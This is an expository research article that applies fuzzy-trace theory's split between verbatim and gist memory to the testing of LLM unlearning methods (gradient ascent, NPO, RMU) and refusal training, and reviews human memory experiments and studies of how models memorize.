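# Verbatim suppression and gist retention in unlearning and refusal training

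## Verbatim memory, gist memory and what it means to remove knowledge

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, including material that people want removed, such as private details, copyrighted books and help with making weapons. Developers have two common ways of dealing with this once a model exists. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the influence of chosen data or knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Researchers judge both mostly by prompting the model and reading its responses, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. For example, a model that has stopped reciting a passage may still be able to use its content.

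Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed from around 1990, describes a similar gap in human memory. It holds that people store the wording and the meaning of an experience separately and can lose one while keeping the other.

### One fact in several forms

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, worked with 862 facts about 100 invented people. One of the facts concerns a man called Reid Perry, and a model can meet it in at least these forms:

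- The training sentence: "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father."
- A paraphrase: "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry."
- A passage about Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956, which names Reid as one of his children, along with Reed, Raymond and Quentin.
- A question that needs an inference: "Who are Reid Perry's siblings?"

The sibling question is an illustration built on the passage; the other forms are from Wu and colleagues. To answer it, a model has to get from Reid to Richard and from Richard to his other children. (If some training text states the sibling tie outright, the question tests recall and no longer tests inference.)

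Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact and trains the model against the training sentence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training against the sentence lowers the probability of its tokens in that order. After enough training, the model no longer continues "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his" with "father". But the developer never trained on the string "The father of Reid Perry is", and the model may still complete it with "Richard Perry", because whatever links the two names inside the model has not changed enough. It may get the siblings right for the same reason. If the developer tests only the training sentence, the removal will appear to have succeeded.

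Wu and colleagues therefore keep two scores. Their "memorization" score uses a description from the training data, and their "extraction" score uses a paraphrase that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Even before unlearning, a model can complete a sentence it was trained on much more reliably than a new paraphrase of the same fact. When they trained Llama2-7B, a small open model, on a single description of each fact, it gave the correct final element an average probability of 0.95 in the training sentences and 0.47 in unseen paraphrases. Training on several paraphrases of each fact raised the probability in unseen paraphrases to 0.68.

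The final element of the Perry training sentence is the word "father", which a model that had never heard of the family could guess from the shared surname and the word "his". Scores on the final element are therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how such a model would score.

Psychologists have long tested people on much the same forms. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues had people read short texts and, after delays of up to four days, recognise old sentences among paraphrases, inferences and new sentences.

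### Two kinds of trace and three levels of content

A verbatim trace is a memory of the surface form and exact details of an experience. For a word on a list, these include its spelling, font and colour, and the context in which it appeared (Liu and Brainerd, 2026, *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*).

A gist trace is a memory of the meaning of an experience, at any level from the sense of one statement to an overall theme.

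Liu and Brainerd illustrate the difference between verbatim and gist memory with a list containing "pine", "oak" and "willow". Asked later whether "maple" was on the list, someone with a good verbatim trace can say no because they remember the actual words. Someone who remembers only the gist, that the list included trees, is liable to say yes. The claim that verbatim and gist traces are separate is based on decades of experiments on recognition and forgetting.

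Arguments about unlearning tend to run together three levels of content, which the Perry example can keep apart.

| Level | In the example | How to test a model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The sentence "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" | Give the opening words and see whether the model finishes the sentence |
| Specific fact, in any wording | Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father | Ask in new words, or ask something whose answer depends on the fact |
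| General point | Reid Perry comes from a large family | Ask for a summary or a broad judgement |

Which level matters depends on the complaint. A publisher who objects to a model reciting a novel is concerned with the wording, but a person who wants their home address removed is concerned with the fact, and gains nothing if the model gives the address in a different sentence. In biosecurity, the general point is often already in textbooks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove expert-level material such as specialised virology while keeping general biology. Their benchmark uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

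The distinction between verbatim and gist traces does not line up with the split between the first row of the table and the other two, because the two schemes classify names and dates differently. Any paraphrase of the fact that Richard Perry was born in 1956 has to keep the year. In an unlearning test, then, a model that gives the right year in reply to a freshly worded question has shown that it holds more than a string of words. Psychologists, however, usually class such details as verbatim. In its account of the theory, *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* treats a farmer's exact count of 11 cows and 3 dogs as verbatim information and the fact that he has more cows than dogs as gist. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* similarly treats the red color of a bank robber's jacket as verbatim and the fact that someone robbed a bank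 as gist.

The middle row therefore fits both sides of psychology's distinction between verbatim and gist memory. "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" keeps the gist of the training sentence but also carries a precise detail, the name. Separate terms are safer for models. Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Gist-level knowledge is content a model can state or use in wording it was not trained on, including both precise facts and general points. The difference affects scoring because a model might lose "1956" and still place Richard Perry's birth in the 1950s, which a test that accepts only the exact year would record as complete forgetting.

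### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

In the standard set-up, the forget set is the texts or facts that unlearning is meant to remove from a trained model, and the retain set is those it is meant to leave intact. The natural standard of success is a reference model, trained in the same way but without the forget set, because the knowledge is really absent from it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define a strict version of this standard, called exact unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned models to have the same probability distribution as models retrained without the forget set, which is a stronger condition than agreement on a finite list of prompts.

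Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining a large commercial model to check a deletion usually costs too much, and that outside auditors cannot access the training data. This is one reason researchers use facts about invented people. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The facts enter the model only through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, so a researcher can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set and compare the two.

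Comparison with a model that never learned the fact guards against both removing too little and suppressing too much. Such a model still gives "Richard" some small probability as the name of Reid Perry's father, and removal means lowering the probability to about that level. If the probability falls much lower, so that the model avoids "Richard" more than it avoids other common names, it differs from a model that never learned the fact, because the avoidance is a trace of that fact.

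People also mean two different things by successful unlearning. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, where the model should be as if it had never been trained on particular records, from knowledge-level unlearning, where the developer wants to erase everything a model could learn or derive from those records. Data-level unlearning suits privacy law, while knowledge-level unlearning is the usual aim when the concern is dangerous capabilities. Jia and colleagues call knowledge-level unlearning the less well-defined of the two.

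In the Perry example, a model can easily achieve one of the two aims without the other. Suppose the training sentence is in the forget set and the passage about Richard and his four children is in the retain set. A model retrained without the sentence would fully satisfy the data-level standard but could still say who Reid's father is. Wu and colleagues picked 100 of their 862 facts at random for removal, so a passage about one person was likely to contain some facts to forget and others to keep. The problem is worse with real training data because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a fact may derive from records that nobody has identified. A reference model shows how a model behaves without a fact only if the forget set contained every text that conveyed it.

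A method can suppress knowledge or remove it. Suppression makes the model less likely to express the knowledge, which stays in the model. Removal changes the model so that it behaves like the reference model, even when it is given new cues or trained further. One test prompt isn't enough to tell them apart. For example, one simple unlearning method trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, and that reply would look the same whether the knowledge had been suppressed or removed.

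### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in front of it. Gradient ascent increases the loss on the forget set instead:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\ell(\theta_t, x)\right]$$

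Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, D_f for the forget set and ℓ for the loss on a text x. Ordinary training has a minus sign where this has a plus, but the loss being increased here has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization*, using a simplified classifier, that the update from a forgotten example stays about as large after the model stops predicting it as it was before. The parameters keep changing, and a language model trained this way ends up writing gibberish.

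Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and drops the preferred ones, so that each item in the forget set is simply an answer to avoid. The loss, which training now minimises, is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

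where r is the probability the model now gives to answer y after prompt x, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began, and β is a positive setting. Working out the gradient gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β at 1, once the answer has become a tenth as likely as it was, the multiplier is down to about 0.18, so the method eases off on items it has already dealt with. As β approaches zero the easing disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. One point of vocabulary can mislead: Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is nearly the opposite of the sense defined above.

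Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes its loss in two parts. The forget part pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, scaled up by a constant. The retain part penalises any difference between the model's activations on retain-set text and those of a frozen copy of the original model. A coefficient balances the two. Text on the unwanted subject then produces noisy activations that the later layers can make little use of. The method goes back to Li and colleagues. Instead of a random direction, their first version, CUT, used the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some topic and on "You are an expert at" it.

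These objectives depend on wording to different degrees. Gradient ascent and NPO change the probability of particular strings, so they affect a fact only to the extent that this change spreads to other wordings. A developer can widen the target by including several paraphrases in the forget set. RMU has no target answer and aims to disrupt the processing of a whole subject. Li and colleagues designed CUT with this aim, assuming no access to their own test questions and using research papers and code documents as the forget set. Experiments on how far each method's effects extend have given mixed results.

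### Refusal training, and the place of the theory

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, usually with examples that pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. It changes how the model replies to requests it recognises as forbidden, but is not designed to erase the knowledge needed to answer them.

The Center for AI Safety's 2024 paper *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the unlearning method CUT, sharply distinguished refusal, which suppresses hazardous knowledge, from unlearning, which removes it from the model entirely. This describes the intention of each method reasonably well, but it was too confident about the results, since later studies often recovered the "unlearned" knowledge with a little further training.

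Using fuzzy-trace theory to design and interpret tests of unlearning and refusal is a proposal, and no published study appears to have done it, although one could easily go unnoticed in a literature this large. The theory concerns memories of particular experiences, while a model's parameters blend the effects of a vast number of texts, so the theory's claims about people cannot be assumed to apply to models.

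Researchers have used the theory with language models for other purposes. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (2025) mentions ReadAgent, which prompts a model to imitate how people read long texts, and work by Ding and colleagues that makes gist a central step in causal reasoning. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) may be the nearest precedent. It ran classic human-memory experiments on language models but left the balance between verbatim and gist memory as a next step.

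## How verbatim and gist memories are stored, retrieved and forgotten in people

Before fuzzy-trace theory, researchers studying memory for sentences generally assumed that people work out the meaning from their memory of the words and then forget the words. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, calls this a popular misconception. She and Brainerd proposed that people form a verbatim trace and a gist trace of the same experience at the same time, and that neither derives from the other. If the gist does not depend on the wording, forgetting the wording need not damage the gist.

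### Storing wording and meaning in parallel

If verbatim and gist traces form in parallel, people should sometimes have one without the other. Very brief displays come close to producing gist alone. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, subjects saw lists of related words, in some conditions for only 20 milliseconds per word. In every condition, they later mistakenly recognised related words that had not appeared. Reyna cites similar priming studies, in which people who see "doctor" too briefly to recognise it afterwards are still quicker to process "nurse".

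Nonsense syllables are the reverse case because they have a form but no meaning. People remember them briefly, and at first also mistake similar syllables for ones they have seen. Unlike mistakes based on meaning, these mistakes do not last.

Experiments with brief displays show that a word's meaning can affect people who do not remember the word. This is weaker evidence for a stored gist memory than it seems, because temporary activation of related words would produce the same effect without one.

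### How cues bring back one trace or the other

People can retain a memory that they fail to recall. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories. People who saw the category names during recall produced more words than those who did not, especially when the list was long and each category contained few words. The people without the names had evidently retained many words that they could not produce unaided.

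According to fuzzy-trace theory, the type of cue affects which trace a person retrieves. The original item is the best cue for the verbatim trace, while a new item with the same meaning is more likely to retrieve the gist. Verbatim traces are also easier to retrieve soon after the event and when the experimenter asks for the exact wording.

Verbatim and gist traces have opposite effects when a test item is new but resembles something the person studied, such as "maple" after a list of trees. The gist trace favours accepting the item, while the verbatim trace favours rejecting it. Similarly, someone who has read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may accept "The bird is under the table" unless they remember the original wording. Psychologists use the term "recollection rejection" for rejecting a new sentence because one remembers that wording. If the person did read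 the test sentence, both traces favour accepting it.

Reyna and Kiernan tested people on sentences they had read and on new sentences with the same meaning. Soon after reading, recognising an original sentence did not predict accepting the new version. After a week, people who recognised the original were more likely to accept the new version, because by then they were judging both by gist. When the experimenters strengthened verbatim memory by repeating the sentences and testing sooner, people who recognised the original tended to reject the new version. If gist were derived from wording, recognising the original should have made people more likely to accept the new version from the start.

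### Remembering a word that was never on the list

The best-known experiment on gist-based errors is one that James Deese published in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Psychologists call it the DRM paradigm, after the three of them. Roediger and McDermott used 24 lists of 15 words, and every word on a list is an associate of one word that is missing from it. Abadie and Rousselle (2023), in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, give these words from one such list:

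> note, sound, piano, sing, radio, band

The missing word is "music". After studying the lists, people see a mix of studied, missing and unrelated words and say which ones they studied.

People often accept the missing word about as readily as the words they saw. Abadie and Rousselle cite one experiment in which people falsely recognised 81% of the missing words. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found large differences between them, with some misleading 60% or more of the subjects. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review by Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), reports that four or five related words are enough to produce the error. Warning people about the missing word beforehand reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

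People sometimes vividly remember being presented with something that was never presented, an error called phantom recollection. For example, a person may report that "music" was the second word on a list that didn't include it. This typically happens when someone has studied many items with a shared meaning, which makes the gist very strong, and the test item is an excellent cue for that gist. Phantom recollection complicates the theory's usual account, in which retrieving a verbatim memory brings back the particular moment and retrieving a gist memory produces only a sense of familiarity.

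Conjoint recognition lets researchers estimate how common phantom recollection is by comparing people's answers under different instructions, without asking them to describe their experience. In one DRM experiment, phantom recollection accounted for 75% of the false recognition of missing words and vaguer gist memory for 24%. Abadie and Rousselle used a much shorter delay, analysing results from 38 children aged 8 to 10 and 34 young adults who studied eight related words and did a number task for a few seconds before the test. Adults and children falsely recognised related new words at similar rates, 47% and 42%, but phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' errors and only 16% of the children's.

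Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, objected to calling such errors false memories. Someone who accepts "music" accurately remembers what the list was about and lacks only the wording, so Schooler would call the memory fuzzy. That seems right for many of the errors, but it fits phantom recollection badly, because a person who recalls hearing "music" second has a specific memory of an event that did not happen.

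### Does memory for wording fade faster?

Brainerd and Reyna argue that verbatim memory drops towards nothing while gist memory stays fairly stable. Part of their case is a prediction that people will repeat false memories more consistently than true ones. For example, a person studies a list that includes "piano" but not "music". Soon afterwards, they say yes to "piano" because they remember seeing it. A week later that verbatim trace has mostly gone, so a second yes has to come from gist, and some answers change. A yes to "music" depends on gist both times. Reyna concludes that, other things being equal, truthful witnesses will be less consistent across interviews than witnesses with false memories based on meaning, which is awkward for courts. Coane and colleagues list several studies in which false memories outlasted true ones, and one with a conflicting result.

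The best-known contrary result is from Slamecka and McElree in 1983. According to Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, the study used word lists, word pairs and sentences, and tested both verbatim and gist memory for the sentences. Tests came soon after learning, a day later and five days later. People who had studied the material more times scored higher at every delay, but their scores fell by about the same amount as everyone else's. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, report the same pattern from their earlier work on verbal material.

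These parallel curves compare well-learned material with less well-learned material, so they do not directly contradict the claim that wording fades faster than gist. But they make it harder to argue that gist lasts longer just because people initially learn it better. A study by Christiaansen, also summarised by Sacripante and colleagues, is more relevant. It gave people a multiple-choice test about a prose passage. They did best on questions about the main character, followed by the paragraph, the gist of sentences and, last, the wording of sentences, but memory for all four faded at similar rates.

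Sacripante and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 232 participants. Each person heard two very short stories and retold them. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle down a hill, discover that the brakes are broken and hit a tree. The broken brakes counted as gist, while the boy's position on the handlebars counted as a peripheral detail. Together, the two stories had 12 gist points and 12 peripheral details.

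| Average points recalled, out of 12 | Immediately | After 1 to 5 days | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, gist | 9.8 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Experiment 1, details | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, gist | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Experiment 2, details | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Experiment 3, gist | 9.9 | no test | 5.6 |
| Experiment 3, details | 7.0 | no test | 1.6 |

Over the first few days, people forgot gist and details at rates that were not reliably different. Over a month, they forgot details faster than gist in all three experiments. The third experiment left out the middle test, so practice from that test cannot explain the difference.

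The finding that people forget gist and detail at equal rates over the first few days depends on how one measures forgetting. In the first experiment, people lost 0.8 points of gist and 1.6 points of detail by the middle test, or 8% and 24% of their initial scores. The statistical model compared changes in the odds of recalling a point, and the two declines are closer on that scale. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about which scale is right.

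A related problem affects any rate of loss read from a forgetting curve. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) explains that the curve depends on how many memories lie near the threshold for recall, as well as on how fast each one weakens. Suppose the strengths of gist and detail memories each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average gist memory starts 1.5 units above the threshold and the average detail 0.5 units above it. If every memory then weakens by one unit, recall of gist falls from 93% to 69% and recall of details from 69% to 31%. Details appear to fade much faster than gist, although every memory has weakened equally.

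The stories also leave the question about wording open. Sacripante and colleagues compared memory for central and minor facts, and they gave credit for a detail in any phrasing, so "the kid was up on the handlebars" would count. Someone could remember a minor fact without remembering any of the words that conveyed it.

With pictures, the advantage of gist can disappear or reverse. In *The effect of encoding task on the forgetting of object gist*, Hu, Zhou and Yang (2021) showed students 180 pictures of common objects and tested them after 10 minutes, a day, a week and a month. To test gist, they named an object and asked whether it had been among the pictures. To test detail, they showed either the original picture or a similar one of the same kind of object, and asked whether it was the one the student had seen. The three experiments, with 26 students each, differed in what the students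 did with each picture at the start.

When students had named the objects, their gist memory was better at 10 minutes and at one day, but not significantly different at a week or a month. By then they had lost about the same share of their initial accuracy for gist (76%) and detail (71%). Students who had silently described each picture's features lost 90% of their gist accuracy but only 44% of their detail accuracy (53% after a correction for two outliers). Imagining a scene around the object also slowed the forgetting of detail.

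The tests may have favoured detail. The students had studied pictures, so the detail test often showed them exactly what they had seen, which is the best cue for a verbatim trace according to fuzzy-trace theory. The gist test showed them only a printed word. But the students took the same two tests in all three experiments, and which kind of memory lasted longer still depended on what they had first done with the pictures. That result is hard to reconcile with a rule that details always fade first.

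On balance, people usually remember more gist than detail after a month, at least for stories. It remains unsettled whether memory for the wording fades faster than memory for the gist, or only starts closer to the point where people can no longer recall it.

### Gist cues and detail cues

Hu and Yang (2023), in *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting of gist*, tested whether the cue could account for some of these conflicting results. The 29 people they analysed, out of 30 recruited, watched 36 film clips of about 24 seconds each. A short title served as the cue, appearing before each clip and again at the test. Half of the titles gave the gist, such as "couple fighting", and half named a visual detail, such as "white piano". The test used three-option questions about the plot and about details like the colour of a sweater. Each person was tested on different clips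 after 10 minutes, a day and a week.

Hu and Yang measured forgetting as the share of their accuracy at 10 minutes that people had lost after a week. Gist cues slowed forgetting of gist, and detail cues slowed forgetting of details. The interaction between cue type and memory type was significant, F(1, 28) = 8.71, p = .006, but the separate comparisons for gist (p = .05) and details (p = .04) were only just significant.

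A person who remembers nothing will still get a third of three-option questions right by guessing, so the last column below subtracts that third before calculating the loss. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, and it combines clips that people found more and less interesting.

| Cue and memory tested | Correct at 10 minutes | Correct at 1 week | Share lost | Share lost, allowing for guessing |
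|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist cue, gist | 82% | 65% | 21% | 35% |
| Gist cue, details | 64.5% | 45% | 30% | 63% |
| Detail cue, gist | 82% | 60% | 27% | 45% |
| Detail cue, details | 59.5% | 47.5% | 20% | 46% |

After the adjustment, detail cues still help people remember details, and gist cues still help them remember gist. But Hu and Yang also reported that, with detail cues, people forgot details more slowly than gist, and the adjustment removes that difference. The benefit of detail cues for details also comes largely from lower initial accuracy, since accuracy after a week was nearly the same with either cue (47.5% and 45%).

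The design also limits what the study can show about retrieval. Because the same title appeared before the clip and at the test, it may have directed people's attention while they watched, helped them find the memory later, or both. Separating these effects would require showing one kind of cue before the clip and the other at the test. Hu and Yang also found no significant correlation between how fast people forgot gist and how fast they forgot details (r = 0.19), which they took as a sign that the two processes are relatively independent. However, a study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate correlation.

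### One memory strength or two traces

The simplest rival to fuzzy-trace theory is signal-detection theory, which treats memory strength as a single dimension. Each test item produces some amount of evidence that it was studied, and the person says yes if that evidence passes a threshold. People say yes to "music" because it resembles the studied words closely enough. This account doesn't require a separate gist trace, and wording is harder to remember because telling the original from a close copy takes stronger evidence.

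Brainerd and his colleagues have tried to settle the matter by studying what they call deep distortions, in which people's answers imply that several incompatible things are true. In *Deep distortions in faces and places*, Bialer and Brainerd (2025) showed 118 students pictures of 100 famous faces. Each picture came with one statement, which the student had ten seconds to judge true or false. For a portrait of Alexander Hamilton, the statement could give his name, give a wrong name (James Madison or John Adams), or join two of the three names with "or".

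Because the man in the portrait cannot be both Hamilton and Madison, the share of people who accept "Hamilton" and the share who accept "Madison" should logically add up to the share who accept "Hamilton or Madison". Averaged over all the faces, students accepted the right name 61% of the time and the two wrong names 37% and 40% of the time, a total of 138%, even though only one name can be right. They accepted "the right name or the first wrong name" only 62% of the time, while the separate rates for those two names add up to 98%. In a second experiment, 120 students judged photographs of places around their campus, and the total was 132%.

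Fuzzy-trace theory explains this by gist, since a student who remembers only that the man was one of the American founders has a reason to accept any of the three names. But a single memory strength with a threshold can also explain it, because all three names may exceed the threshold. Bialer and Brainerd therefore rely on a further prediction. If students based all their answers on one kind of evidence, the faces whose right names they accepted often should also be the faces for which they often accepted wrong names. Across faces, the correlations between acceptance of the right name and acceptance of each wrong name were −0.02 and −0.09. For places, they were −0.07 and −0.10.

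This is evidence against the simplest single-strength account, but it doesn't fit the gist account perfectly either. If the same gist supports both "Hamilton" and "Madison", we would expect some positive correlation between them. Bialer and Brainerd suggest that the gists match imperfectly. For example, someone looking at Lisa Kudrow might accept Courteney Cox based on the gist "actress from *Friends*" but not "blonde actress". The two wrong names did correlate with each other, at 0.27 in both experiments.

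They also fitted a conjoint-recognition model to the answers. The estimate for verbatim retrieval was zero in both experiments, even for students who had been on campus for at least seven semesters. The estimate for gist retrieval of the right answer was 0.40 for faces and 0.62 for places. The model fitted well, but this is only modest evidence for it, because it has five adjustable parameters and was fitted to only six acceptance rates.

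The results for the ten AI-generated faces in the first experiment suggest more caution about the acceptance rates' failure to add up. Nobody could have known these faces, and their names were invented. Students accepted the first two names 31% and 29% of the time, and accepted the two joined by "or" 38% of the time. The separate rates add up to 1.58 times the joint rate, the same ratio as for the famous faces (98% against 62%). People can evidently produce this pattern by guessing, with no memory of the face. The total for three names was lower for the AI-generated faces (93%) than for the famous ones (138%), but most of that gap comes from students accepting the famous faces' correct names more often.

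Each student also saw only one statement about each picture. Bialer and Brainerd acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether any one student remembers several incompatible things as true. Asking the same student about Hamilton and then about Madison would let the first answer influence the second.

The sentence experiments by Reyna and Kiernan are harder to explain with a single memory strength. Anything that strengthened memory for a sentence should also have made a close paraphrase seem more familiar, yet repeating the original made people who recognised it more likely to reject the paraphrase. This is easier to explain if people retrieve something specific about the wording and use it to judge that the paraphrase is new.

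### Spreading activation and source monitoring

The activation-monitoring account attributes the word-list errors to associations between words. Reading "piano", "note" and "band" activates "music" in a person's mental network, perhaps several times. At the test, the person must work out whether "music" feels familiar because it was on the list or because they thought of it themselves. Psychologists call this judgement source monitoring, and a false memory occurs when it fails.

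Good evidence supports the account. Coane and colleagues report that no other factor predicts false recall as well as how strongly the list words call the missing word to mind, and that only one factor predicts false recognition better. Errors still occur when people study the list with divided attention, as expected if activation is automatic. Warnings reduce these errors, presumably by making people monitor more carefully. The results with very brief word displays also fit the account, since activation can occur before a person recognises the word.

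Defenders of fuzzy-trace theory answer that associations cannot explain why the errors last. Reyna argues that experiments have ruled out activation, whether during study or during the test, as the reason false memories are stable. Associations between particular items also do not explain how people apply what they have learned to new cases that look quite different. Lists with a more coherent theme produce more errors, which suggests that people respond to the overall meaning.

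Theme and association are hard to separate, however, because words that share a theme are usually strongly associated too. In early studies, lists of associates produced more false memories than lists drawn from a single category, but the associates were also more strongly linked to the missing word. In one study that matched the strength of those links, both kinds of list produced false memories at the same rate.

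Lists of words that only look or sound alike also create false memories, and so do lists of invented words, which have no shared meaning from which to form a gist. Global matching models explain these cases more easily. They treat each memory as a collection of features, which can include sound, spelling and meaning, and a test word seems familiar to the extent that it shares features with everything in memory. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the theories readily accounts for all the results.

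Schooler complained more broadly that everyone has their own theoretical distinctions in memory and nobody wants to use anyone else's. The distinction between verbatim and gist resembles several older ones but does not always agree with them. Brainerd and Reyna link verbatim memory to vivid recollection, whereas George Mandler linked memory for an item's perceptual form to mere familiarity. Schooler also found the theory of little use for errors caused by misinformation. If a witness saw a stop sign and someone later mentions a yield sign, the witness may end up with two specific memories, one true and one false. Knowing that people store wording and gist separately does not help to predict which of these two memories the witness will report.

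The evidence for fuzzy-trace theory is therefore strongest when people confuse a new item with an old one that means the same thing. This is the relevant case for tests of unlearning, because the usual worry is that a model will give the same information in other words.

### Predictions to test outside human memory

Some of the theory's predictions are only about which answers are right under which conditions, so researchers can test them on a system that has no experience of remembering.

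If memory for wording is separate from memory for content, it should be possible to weaken the first while leaving the content usable, and also to do the reverse. Evidence that people lose wording first would not be enough to show this separation. Reciting a passage exactly is harder than answering a question about it, so a general weakening of a single kind of memory would also affect recitation first. A convincing test needs a treatment that damages content more than wording, or measures of the two that start out equally difficult.

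If retrieval is cue-specific, the original wording should be the better cue for retrieving more wording, and a new phrasing should be relatively better for retrieving content. The evidence would be an interaction between the type of cue and what is retrieved, like the one Hu and Yang found, after allowing for guessing. An experimenter who can copy a system's memory can test each copy with a different cue after identical learning, which avoids the problem that cues can also shape what people learn.

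Memory for wording should fade faster than memory for content over the same period. The human evidence is least settled on this point, so failing to find the difference in another system would be only weak evidence that the system is unlike people. A language model does not forget just because time passes, and the nearest equivalent is probably further training on unrelated text. Researchers would need to measure memory for wording and content at several points during that training, and check that the result holds whether they count the loss in percentage points or as a share of the starting score.

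## Whether language models hold wording and meaning separately

A language model can retain a text in two ways. Training on the text changes the model's weights, and the change lasts from one conversation to the next. Putting the text in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and the model keeps only temporary data about it. Unlearning works on the weights, but most experiments that copy human memory tests put the material in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about the kind of memory that unlearning is meant to change.

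### Training on fact sheets and on varied documents

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish verbatim memorization from factual and stylistic memorization. In factual memorization, a model can use the content of a training text in different wording. They test this by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents. In stylistic memorization, the model's output resembles the training text in format and phrasing but has different content.

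They used GPT-4o to invent events and describe each one in a fact sheet, which outlined the people, places and other details in a structured form, and in a set of documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them on four-option questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the relevant document.

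The models' loss on the fact sheets fell to nearly zero almost immediately, so they could predict the text almost word for word. Yet training on the sheets improved their answers less than training on any other version. Training on the varied documents improved the answers most, long before the strongest models could recite the ends of all the documents. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, so that the texts repeated more often, they saw only verbatim memorization.

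One kind of training produced wording with little usable content, and another produced better answers without full recitation. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if models held wording and meaning separately. But the training set had only about 66 fact sheets, so the models saw each one many more times than they saw each document. We cannot tell from this experiment whether uniform wording or heavy repetition was responsible.

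The more serious problem is that accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented stories tend to be like, which would help them pick plausible answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot cleanly separate factual from stylistic memorization. The small difference in improvement between trained and omitted events is a better measure of factual memorization than the overall improvement.

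### How much of a recited passage is stored

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued that it is mostly wrong to picture a model as having a separate verbatim memory held in identifiable weights. They worked with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They trained two copies of a partly trained model further on nearly the same data, but repeatedly inserted some new passages into one copy's data. The other copy served as an approximate reference model.

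Models that were better at predicting text in general also memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages. Shuffling the words of a passage usually made it harder to memorize, although shuffling should make little difference to a system that simply stored strings. The copy trained without the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the copy trained on them had memorized.

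Huang and colleagues also transplanted activations from the copy that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. This could make the second copy produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but hardly ever four. In most layers, more than half of the transplants that produced the next token still worked when the second copy's own weights did that layer's computation. Much of the computation used to recite a passage therefore came from ordinary training. In a few early layers, only about 30% still worked, so these layers probably store more passage-specific information. The transplants used a model with only 160 million parameters, so a larger model might divide the computation differently.

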